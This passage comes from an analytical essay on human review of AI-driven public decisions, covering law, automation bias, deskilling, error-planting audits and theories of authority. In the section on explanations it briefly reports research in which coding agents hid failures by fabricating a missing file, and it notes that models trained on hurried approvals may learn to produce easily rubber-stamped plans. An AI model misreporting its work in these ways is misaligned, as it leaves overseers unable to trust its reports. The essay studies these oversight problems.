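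A claimant who invoked the duty could easily lose, because courts mostly let public authorities decide what inquiries to make. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, judges explained that courts will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough to decide, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible or desirable.

The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI, and suggests that courts could review decisions more closely when AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard is enough, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more a rational decision depends on information about the system's reliability. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal confirmed that an authority with wide discretion has a greater need for the relevant information,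 which gives Huq some support.

Craig's concern seems more serious in practice. Under the existing standard, an agency that had commissioned one mediocre test might be able to show that it had asked about reliability, and a judge could find its inquiries thin but not irrational. The Joint Committee also found that people often do not know that AI has affected them, and this makes it hard for them to go to court over an official's failure to ask whether it was reliable.

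### A refusal at the disability agency

Suppose the disability agency is British and its AI proposes to refuse a claim from a woman with multiple sclerosis. Her rights depend on how the agency handles that proposal.

| What the agency does | Solely automated, by the ICO's criteria? | Article 22C safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the refusal, and an official looks at it only if she objects | Yes | Apply |
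| Has an official check one refusal in ten before it goes out | Yes, if hers is among the other nine | Apply to the other nine |
| Has an official sign every refusal without opening the file | Yes | Apply, though the agency may not realise it |
| Has an official study every file, with power to change the result | No | Do not apply |

In the first three arrangements, the agency also needs more than safeguards because the decision uses medical data. According to the ICO, it could rely on her explicit consent, but someone who needs the money to pay her rent is hardly free to refuse. Otherwise a law would have to require or authorise the automated decision, and the agency would have to meet one of the conditions for substantial public interest. An agency that relies on routine signatures may have none of this in place. It would then be breaking the law unknowingly, because it believes an official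 decides every claim.

The agency could solve its legal problem by adopting the fourth arrangement, but because its officials are less accurate than the AI, giving them full discretion over every file could produce more wrong decisions. If Parliament authorised the first arrangement instead, the claimant would keep her rights to receive information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the refusal. The agency could also regularly check a random sample of decisions for mistakes that nobody contests. That combination might well be more accurate, and the official who handled her objection would have more time to listen to her.

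If the refusal depends on what counts as hardship, that comparison settles little, and the claimant may want a person to consider the question before the agency refuses her. The statute leaves open whether she has a moral right to that, even if it makes decisions somewhat less accurate.

### Rules that keep certain decisions for people

Under the AI Act, an organisation using remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd, may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. This is a large exception because these are among the main uses of such systems.

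Two people can reduce false matches even if each is a worse judge than the machine. Suppose a system reports 1,000 matches, 950 of them correct. Each checker confirms 90% of the correct matches and 40% of the false ones, so each is right about 88% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the numbers that both confirm are

0.9² × 950 ≈ 770 correct matches

0.4² × 50 = 8 false matches

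The share of false matches falls from 5% to about 1%, but the checkers also reject 180 correct matches. Someone who thinks a wrongful arrest is much worse than a missed suspect could accept that. In practice the benefit would probably be smaller, since two people comparing the same blurred photographs are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The requirement that they check separately is important because the second person's confirmation may add very little if she sees that the first has already agreed.

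Some American states have made a similar choice about health insurance. Since January 2025, California has allowed only doctors and other qualified health professionals to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial personally and exercise independent judgment. Texas goes further and bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make any part of an adverse decision.

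If an insurer automatically pays for whatever its AI approves, the doctor can only turn refusals into approvals. A doctor less accurate than the AI would then make the insurer pay for some unnecessary treatment, but would not deprive any patient of care that the AI had approved. That is acceptable if wrongly refusing treatment does much more harm than wrongly paying for it. Texas's rule is harder to defend on these grounds. Once AI is better at judging medical need, withholding its analysis from the reviewer could lead her to refuse patients she would have approved with its help.

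Colorado took a broader approach in a 2024 act covering AI in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and insurance. The act let a person who received an adverse decision correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. It made an exception when an appeal was not in her best interest, such as when delay might endanger her life. The legislature later postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, and critics kept pressing for a narrower law. The 2024 text is therefore a better guide to what legislators wanted from human review than to what companies must now do.

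Like the European right to contest, the Colorado appeal came after the decision and let the person add information, so it could help them even if the reviewer was usually less accurate than the AI. But the law included no test of whether the reviewer's changes improved decisions. It also required human review only where "technically feasible", which is a strange condition because the obstacle is more likely to be the cost of hiring a reviewer.

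Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal government first issued in 2019, requires more human involvement in more serious decisions. Before using a system, a department must complete an impact assessment that assigns it a level from 1 to 4, based on how much its decisions affect people's rights, health and economic interests, and how long the effects last. At levels 1 and 2, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels 3 and 4, where the effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision. The government revised the directive in 2025 and gave departments until June 2026 to bring older systems into line.

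This resembles the case for a veto over rare, serious and irreversible actions, but the directive applies the rule to common decisions too. A department that handles 100,000 serious cases a year must have a person decide every one, and reviewers can't spend hours on each. The directive doesn't require less human involvement just because the system becomes more accurate. A department could reduce the need for a person by making mistakes easier to undo. For instance, if it kept paying a disability benefit until an appeal was over, a wrong cancellation would be much less likely to cost the claimant her home, and the case for letting the system make the first decision alone would be stronger.

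## Why human review becomes a rubber stamp, and what can restore it

Most laws on automated decisions assume that a reviewer with enough time, training and authority will catch the AI's mistakes. In practice, such a reviewer may give *rubber-stamp review*, which is human approval that involves little scrutiny and almost never changes the outcome. The problem is the lack of scrutiny, because a careful reviewer of a nearly perfect AI would also change almost nothing.

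Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green's first criticism is that, according to most of the evidence, people can't reliably do what any of these documents require. They follow incorrect algorithmic advice and overrule correct advice. Green's evidence concerns older systems, but most causes of poor review get worse as AI becomes more accurate.

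### Rare errors, little time and the cost of disagreeing

The official who reviewed refusals at the disability agency objected to 60% of the wrong refusals and 15% of the correct ones. Suppose she is equally good at reviewing other decisions and spends ten minutes on each.

| AI's error rate | Claims reviewed per mistake caught | Time per mistake caught | Share of her objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
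| 7% | 24 | 4 hours | 23% |
| 1% | 167 | 28 hours | 4% |
| 0.1% | 1,667 | 278 hours | 0.4% |

Her skill is the same in every row, but with the best AI she works for about seven weeks to catch one mistake, and roughly 249 of every 250 objections she raises are wrong. If she learns from experience, she will stop trusting her doubts. Approving everything would then be reasonable, and in all three rows it would leave the agency with fewer mistakes than letting her objections stand. The real decline is probably steeper, because the mistakes a better AI still makes tend to be harder to see.

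Agencies often adopt AI partly to save labour, so a manager who learns that each mistake caught takes 278 hours will want to cut the ten minutes. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* cites research suggesting that clinicians under time pressure tend to accept an AI's results without analysing them properly. Time pressure also makes the work unpleasant for people who do try to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. The experts often went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer that the AI graded too generously, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

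Disagreeing also usually takes more effort than agreeing. On Allegheny County's child-protection hotline, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory flag but not to follow one. Disagreeing is riskier, too. If an official approves a wrong refusal, she can say that the system recommended it, but if she blocks a correct one, the mistake is hers alone. As the AI improves, a growing share of her objections will be wrong, and her colleagues will have less reason to back her.

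She may also consult those colleagues less. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professionals learn to oversee AI partly by asking one another for advice, and that an AI whose output looks certain may discourage them from asking. This is a theory, and Banks does not measure the effect.

### Deference and explanations

Automation bias can mislead even very experienced reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating only 19.8% of the time, compared with 79.7% when it was correct. For very experienced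 radiologists, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%.

The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists defer to a real product. But a real product could easily earn more trust than those suggestions did, because an AI that is wrong once in 1,000 cases will usually give its users hundreds of correct answers before its first mistake. Green cites evidence that training can reduce automation bias but doesn't remove it, even when people have explicit instructions to check the system's output.

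Green reports studies in which explanations did not help people use an algorithm's predictions better, though policymakers often hope they will. Sometimes the explanations made people trust wrong predictions more, and in one study this happened even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reaches a similar conclusion about medicine, and adds that people defer more when an answer is hard to check.

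An explanation is particularly weak evidence when the system under review wrote it. If the agency's AI overlooked a letter from the claimant's doctor, its summary of the file will probably omit the letter too. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe experienced programmers who treat a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. They also cite research in which agents hid failures from users, for example by fabricating a file they could not find. A more capable AI can write a more convincing explanation whether it is right or wrong, and fewer people can check its work without an explanation. Jain and colleagues had some success showing people the AI's evidence but not its verdict, though the AI still selected the evidence.

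### Forty-eight doctors and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI breaks down. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests.

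The researchers controlled how often the advice was right. It was correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. As a further clue, the images shown with the last ten came from different recordings.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half classified each sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds. Psychologists call the second procedure *cognitive forcing* because it forces people to think about a case before they see a recommendation that might sway them.

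Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer averaged 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. After the experiment, six of the 48 participants said they had noticed the AI becoming less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

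There were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong, so participants who were right on 58% of the recordings gave the AI's wrong answer on the other 42%. They would have made some of these mistakes without the AI, but the people who judged first became less accurate after they saw its answer.

Participants' unaided accuracy did not significantly decline during the experiment, but their confidence in their unaided answers did, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves rather than the AI. A higher advertised figure, even a true one, might strengthen that effect.

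Review failed both when the AI was good and when it was bad. In the first block, participants would have been right 90% of the time if they had copied the AI. In the later blocks, they would have done better to ignore it. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want organisations to decide what review is for. An organisation may want people to improve on a good AI, or it may only want them to stop a bad one from making decisions worse than people would make unaided. This experiment suggests that review is unlikely to achieve either.

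Real malfunctions are usually less extreme than a fall to zero, and doctors normally see the patient as well as hear the heart. The mismatched images may also have confused people instead of alerting them. With only 24 people in each group, the result is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Green cites two earlier studies in which judging first helped, but it clearly isn't a reliable solution.

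### What approval rates show

Organisations can easily count how often their reviewers reject an AI's proposals, and the rates vary widely. Bail judges in one American city overrode 18% of an algorithm's recommendations, and Allegheny's hotline workers rejected 34% of its flags. In the Scottish breast-screening service, people dismissed 96% of the warnings that only the AI had raised, mostly within half a minute.

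Such a rate is weak evidence of how good the review is, but it is more informative alongside the system's error rate. Prisons in Catalonia use an algorithm called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates are likely to reoffend. The Eticas Foundation reports that, in most cases, staff seem simply to accept its evaluation. That would matter less if the evaluations were very accurate, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that the only official figures, from 2014, put the tool's specificity at 57%, meaning it rated 43% of the people who did not reoffend as medium or high risk. A careful reviewer would have had many mistakes to find, though with a tool this crude she might not have been able to identify them.

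Police in London showed similar deference to a live facial recognition system. According to research that Green cites, they judged its matches correct about three times as often as the matches were correct.

Counting approvals also misses what happens before the AI reaches a decision. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. GISWatch reports that front-line staff conducted the interview and the system scored each answer from 0 to 8. HIIG, a German research institute, adds that the questions sounded open but had fixed answers. The question about what mainly kept someone from returning to work had 22. A clerk who understood a person's situation well still had to choose one of them, so the profile the clerk could then approve or reject left out much of what the clerk knew.

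Coding agents ask their users for permission before they take certain actions, such as running a command. After many harmless requests, users stop paying close attention, a problem that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls "approval fatigue". The reviewer also wants the work finished, and every refusal delays her own project. A better agent makes fewer harmful requests, so she has even less reason to read each one she gets.

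Review times are somewhat more informative than approval rates. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for approvals that get faster over time, or that take no longer when an agent's actions become more complicated. Either may mean that reviewers are paying less attention, but people also get faster with practice.

### Who takes the blame

Green's second criticism is that policies requiring human oversight make people comfortable with algorithms that governments should not be using, and move responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it. An agency can praise its algorithm as more accurate than people, then answer complaints by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Austria's employment service similarly advertised its algorithm as precise but told critics it was only a "second opinion".

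In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed how the police used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use it were more responsible than the detective.

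Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. A person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Better AI could make her position worse. If the agency's system wrongly cancels one benefit in 1,000, its managers can show that the system is excellent, and the official who signed that one cancellation will look careless, even though she had no realistic chance of spotting the mistake among 999 correct decisions.

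Courts can also rely on human discretion that does very little. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use one that may not change any.

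Green's second criticism applies even if reviewers are excellent. A perfect reviewer could correct every false match, but people who object to police surveillance of their neighbourhood would still object, and the police could cite the excellent review as a reason to continue. This matters only when a system has problems besides its mistakes. Few people object to software that reads payroll records, so a reviewer can usefully correct its errors without raising this concern.

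### Fading skill

Reviewers also need to stay good at the work they review. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice but still has to step in when the machine fails, which is often when the job is hardest. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to AI agents and conclude that overseeing them degrades the overseer's skills.

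The best-known evidence for such a loss of skill with AI comes from colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out possible growths during the examination. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without the AI. If the patients were similar, the doctors were missing about a fifth of the cases they would previously have been expected to find.

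Zhou stresses that the two groups of patients may not have been similar. The study was observational, and the groups differed in their mix of men and women and in how many patients had sedation. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found a decline. But they did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much doctors find. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

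*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The study followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. A colonoscopy counted as a success if the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
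| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but the benefit did not clearly last. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

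The two studies may disagree because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would help a hospital whose system fails for a month, but reviewers work with the AI every day, so their loss of skill could persist.

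Both groups of doctors also continued to do every colonoscopy themselves. An official who only approves an AI's decisions gets less practice than they did, and one hired after the AI arrived may never learn to decide a claim. The more accurate the AI is, the harder it is for an agency to justify letting officials decide claims unaided just for practice, since claimants would bear the extra mistakes.

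Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Some developers train AI on people's approvals. If tired users approve short, confident plans, training may teach the AI to write more of them, and such plans are easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that this has happened, but it resembles what Wen and colleagues found in 2024 when they trained models on the approval of hurried people.

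### Planting errors

Some airport scanners add the image of a knife or a bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and record whether the screener notices. The disability agency could do the same by changing an income figure in a correct decision, sending the claim to an official, and stopping the letter if she approves the altered decision. The share of planted errors she catches is an estimate of her *detection rate*, which the agency can't estimate from her approval rate.

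Suppose she catches 70 of 100 planted errors. The standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

so her true rate is probably between 61% and 79%. If one claim in 50 contains a planted error and she reviews 40 a day, collecting 100 results takes 125 working days. Ten officials could do it between them in two and a half weeks, though this would give only their average.

Planting errors for the official to catch still works if the AI is far better than she is, because the agency knows the right answer in each case it altered. It also gives her something to find when real mistakes are rare. Mitchell and colleagues propose responding to a missed error with a break, different work or retraining, so that help doesn't depend on the official noticing her own fatigue.

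However, officials who are good at spotting wrong income figures may still miss the subtler mistakes the AI actually makes, so the agency should plant real mistakes where it can, such as ones that specialists or claimants have found. Planted errors alone also don't make the official better at telling good decisions from bad. Unless the practice sharpens her judgment, nearly all her objections to the other claims will still be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to score well on the measure without reviewing any better.

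### Blind second judgments

The heart-sound experiment suggests that it is still useful to ask people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Participants' first answers stayed about as accurate when the AI got worse, and most of the damage came from letting people revise them. An organisation could keep the first answers and compare them with the AI's, without asking anyone to reconsider.

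If a person is right with probability p and an AI with probability a, and they make their mistakes independently on yes/no questions, they disagree at a rate of

p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × a

Suppose an official is right 80% of the time and the AI 99%, so they disagree on 20.6% of claims. If the AI's accuracy drops to 90%, they disagree on 26%. About 400 blind judgments by the official would usually be enough to reveal the change, even though the official is still less accurate than the AI and doesn't know anything is wrong.

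This remedy still works when the AI is the better judge, because the agency is looking for a change in the rate and doesn't need to know who was right in each case. But the rate could also change because different kinds of people are applying, so the agency would have to investigate before blaming the AI. Tracking the rate also can't reveal a mistake that the AI has made from the beginning. To find those mistakes, the agency needs to audit random cases against the best evidence it can get.

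Using blind judgments to correct individual decisions is much harder. When an official who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 99% of the time, the AI is right in about 96% of those disagreements. The agency therefore gains nothing by siding with her. It can benefit only if it sends some of the disputed claims to someone more accurate than both, or obtains new evidence such as a medical test.

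### Lighter caseloads and protected disagreement

Giving reviewers more time does not necessarily improve their reviews. Twenty minutes per answer was not enough to help Recchia and colleagues' freelancers. Extra time is more useful if the reviewer can use it to learn something the AI doesn't know. With half an hour, an official who is worse than the AI at judging files can still telephone the claimant and discover that the payroll record belongs to someone else with the same name.

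Breaks and changes of task plausibly reduce fatigue. Regular unaided work should help people keep their skills, and the Norwegian colonoscopy results are consistent with this, since the doctors worked as well after a period without AI as they had before using it. The agency can limit the harm from unaided practice by using old claims whose answers it already knows.

Making it safe to disagree addresses a different cause of rubber-stamping. Faas and colleagues cite earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when she should, control over her own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. An agency can support that intention by requiring no more paperwork for an objection than for an approval, dropping targets for the number of claims processed, and keeping review away from anyone who benefits from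 an approval.

A well-meaning reviewer can still lack the knowledge to judge a decision. If the official in the table acted on every doubt, she would overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones. Protecting reviewers who disagree is therefore safer if their objections send a claim for a second check instead of reversing the decision. At an error rate of 7%, specialists would find a mistake in about one in four of the claims she referred. At 0.1%, they would find one in about 250, and the agency might reasonably limit referrals to decisions that could make someone lose their home.

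### From individual to institutional oversight

Green concludes that governments should stop relying on individual reviewers as the main safeguard and make institutions justify their algorithms instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision. It would also have to show by experiment that any human review it proposes works, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's proposal takes as a model a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

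Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the system is. For the rest, he considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm can make it with little human involvement, because too much could make the results worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion, people should make it, using a trustworthy algorithm only where research shows that it helps. At the disability agency, the AI could read payroll records with little supervision, but officials would decide what counts as hardship.

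Green's proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, who can learn from thousands of cases at once. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to notice a malfunction. But an agency has an interest in a favourable report on its own plans, and a city council may lack the expertise to challenge one. AI systems also change often, so a report on last year's version may be little use for judging this year's. Green argues for a different kind of oversight but does not test it.

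Researchers have begun to develop this kind of test. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses which of an AI's decisions people should review, then checks the arrangement on cases that weren't used to set it up. The method was tried with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records. Alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. So two systems that are about equally accurate alone can need different amounts of human review, depending on how well an organisation can pick out their mistakes.

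The result also depends on what the test assumes about the reviewers. Suppose the disability agency's AI is right on 930 of 1,000 claims, and the 300 claims it is least confident about contain 50 of its 70 mistakes. If officials review those 300 perfectly, accuracy rises from 93% to 98%. If they instead correct 60% of the mistakes and overturn 15% of the correct decisions, they fix 30 claims and spoil about 37, and accuracy falls to just over 92%. The agency can estimate how many mistakes officials correct by planting errors, and how many correct decisions they overturn by having specialists check a sample of the overturned decisions.

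## Why a less accurate decision-maker might still have the right to decide

If officials who correct the disability agency's AI make its decisions worse, anyone who wants them to keep the final say needs a reason other than accuracy. Based on the reopened claims, if the decisions were left to officials, about 80 more in every thousand would differ from the specialists' answer. One of the best-known philosophical theories of authority suggests that officials should defer to the AI.

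### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authority is legitimate when it helps the people under it do what they already have reason to do. *The Service Conception* sets out the central condition, the *normal justification thesis*, which is that you would conform better to the reasons that already apply to you if you let the authority's commands guide you than if you did not. A patient has good reason to take a safe dose of a drug. If she is more likely to take a safe one by following her doctor than by working it out herself, her doctor can have authority over the dose.

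For Raz, the doctor's instruction replaces the patient's own weighing of the reasons. If she treated it as one more piece of evidence and changed the dose whenever her own judgment seemed more convincing, she would make many of the mistakes that following the doctor helps her avoid.

This condition doesn't require the authority to be human. The agency's officials have a duty to apply the statute correctly, and they would do it better by following the AI. So the AI seems to pass Raz's test for authority over the officials, who should then stop second-guessing it. Raz also says a duty to obey is "in some sense owed to the right-holder". It is strange to owe a duty to software, but the officials could owe it to the agency that adopted the software.

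Raz made an exception for matters that people should decide for themselves. Under this *independence condition*, an authority is justified only where acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding for oneself. An AI might choose a better husband for you than you would, but that would not give it authority over whom you marry. At the agency, the exception could protect a claimant's choice of retraining course. It does little to protect the officials' authority to decide, since hardly anyone thinks it important that an official decide for herself what a stranger earned.

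Raz's exception is easiest to defend when people are running their own lives, so it applies less clearly to defining hardship. Voters who define hardship mostly decide about other people's lives, and a claimant they outvote has not decided for herself either. Extending the exception to let a whole public decide how to treat people who can't work, even if it decides badly, therefore takes a further argument about democracy.

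Being more accurate is also not enough if nobody can tell. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises another of Raz's conditions, that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. The agency can point to the reopened claims, but a claimant can't repeat that test. *Authority and Expertise* argues that following experts is useful only if it is easier than assessing the reasons yourself, and that citizens may have reason to follow different experts, in which case no expert has general authority over all of them. Published tests could largely solve this problem for payroll records, but not for hardship, where people disagree about the right answers.

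Authority on Raz's account also varies from person to person. He allowed that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, even if everyone else is. By the same reasoning, a claimant who knows that she earned nothing last year may not be bound by an AI's finding that she had earnings. A benefits agency can't work that way, because its decisions have to bind even people who know better. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues more generally that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test of legitimacy for political authorities.

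### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund asks readers to imagine a few citizens who know better than everyone else what the state should do. It might seem that these people ought to rule, an arrangement called *epistocracy*. The argument for it has three steps:

1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. Some people know better than the rest which decisions those are.
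3. Those people should therefore have authority over the rest.

Estlund is willing to grant the first two steps but rejects the third. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), his reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, he objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

David Estlund thinks that power over people needs a justification every reasonable citizen could accept, and that any test for picking out the wise would fail this standard. If graduates got extra votes, for example, a reasonable person could suspect that they share a bias nobody has measured. That suspicion would be enough to defeat the justification, even if it were wrong.

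Estlund holds that democracy has authority partly because it tends to do better than chance. A coin toss would also treat everyone equally, but nobody wants to settle the law that way. So on his view, a decision-maker can have authority without being the most accurate one available, as long as it tends to do better than chance.

Epistocrats, who defend rule by the competent, have replied in several ways. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes the philosopher Jason Brennan denying that they need to claim that expertise gives anyone a right to rule. They can argue instead that incompetence disqualifies people from holding power over others. A defendant may object to an ignorant jury without claiming that the smartest person in town has a right to try the case.

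A claimant whom an official has wrongly refused could use Brennan's argument. She would need to show only that someone who gets 150 claims in 1,000 wrong should not have authority, not that the AI should have it. Whether this succeeds depends on what competence means. If it is a fixed standard, officials who met it before the AI arrived still meet it. If it means being about as good as the best available alternative, each improvement in AI disqualifies more people, and eventually everyone. Brennan's comparison with juries supports a fixed standard better than a rising one, because nobody thinks an ordinary jury loses its authority when a more perceptive one becomes available.

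Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections would defeat every plausible form of government, including democracy, because a reasonable person can object to any of them. The same problem seems to arise at the agency. Some claimants could reasonably doubt the AI, but others could reasonably ask why they should risk losing a benefit so that a less accurate person can decide. Requiring an arrangement that every reasonable person accepts may therefore rule out both the AI and the human decision-maker. Mulligan concludes that the theory needs a better account of which objections are reasonable. Doubting a well-tested AI's reading of payroll records may come to look as unreasonable as doubting a calculator. Doubting its reading of "hardship" would not, because any test of that reading would have to assume what counts as hardship, which is the question in dispute.

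*Estlund on Epistocracy* agrees that Estlund's argument doesn't block every kind of epistocracy, but offers a more modest reason for not giving experts more power. The options available can depend on who is choosing, so the second-best option in a good set may be better than the best option in a poor one. For example, if claimants told an official about debts or drinking that they would hide from an AI, the official might arrange help that the AI had no reason to consider. But this argument depends on results, so it would fail if claimants were more open with the AI.

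### A judge who could stand in your place

These arguments give little weight to whether the decision-maker is human, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that it matters a great deal. They think that in a democracy, the people who judge should be open to judgment under the same rules. A juror who convicts a defendant could one day be a defendant, which gives judging a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule. An AI can't be in that position, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

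The later paper *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) says this argument would justify keeping some spheres of human judgment even if machines became demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense. It adds that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle.

Almost anyone can become too ill to work, so an official who refuses a disability claim could one day need the benefit herself. But she may have savings and a good pension, so the rule might matter little to her in practice. A panel of citizens that included people who had lived on benefits would fit the ideal better. The ideal also seems to have less force here than in a criminal trial, because a refusal doesn't condemn the claimant as a conviction does. An official who, out of mercy, pays a claimant whose income is slightly over the limit is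 breaking the law. Officials have more room for mercy when they judge hardship, but if some are merciful and others aren't, a claimant's result depends on which official handles her case.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. If the point is to discourage cruelty, the agency could test whether its AI is cruel. A judge's own vulnerability is an indirect safeguard, and many vulnerable people have judged others harshly. The reply is weaker if self-rule is valuable in itself, because a machine's verdict would not be the judgment of an equal, however well the machine tested. This objection will convince people who already value being judged by an equal, but it is hard to say what would persuade someone who lost a benefit because an equal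 made a mistake.

### Someone to answer and someone to listen

An official can explain why she refused a claim, a court can question her, and the agency can discipline her if she decided carelessly. An AI can give reasons at greater length than any official, but punishing it would be pointless, so a person has to be answerable for the agency's decisions. That person doesn't have to decide each claim, and could instead be the manager who chose the AI. Green argued about the wrongful arrest in Detroit that the people who choose a system can be more responsible for its mistakes than those who operate it.

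Being heard is valuable to a claimant in two ways: what she says may change the decision, and listening to her treats her as someone whose view counts. An AI can provide the first benefit, perhaps better than a busy official, because it can read every page she sends and ask as many questions as she is willing to answer. Whether it can provide the second is more doubtful. A 2026 feature in The Nation argues that robot judges can't, because they are "not deliberating; they're just computing". That assumes an answer to a hard question about AI, but the claimant may reasonably care about who listens to her as well as how carefully they listen. A person who signs the decision letter without opening her file provides neither benefit.

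A decision can also be accurate and attentive without anyone being able to follow it. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher applies Estlund's argument to algocracy, his term for rule by algorithm. He focuses on opacity rather than privacy. As public bodies rely on systems too complex for people to understand, citizens lose their ability to take part in public decisions and to see the reasons for them. He argues that the process may lose legitimacy even if algorithms produce better outcomes. Danaher is not optimistic about the remedies, because it would be hard to persuade people to give up systems that work, and people who can't follow a system are poorly placed to review it.

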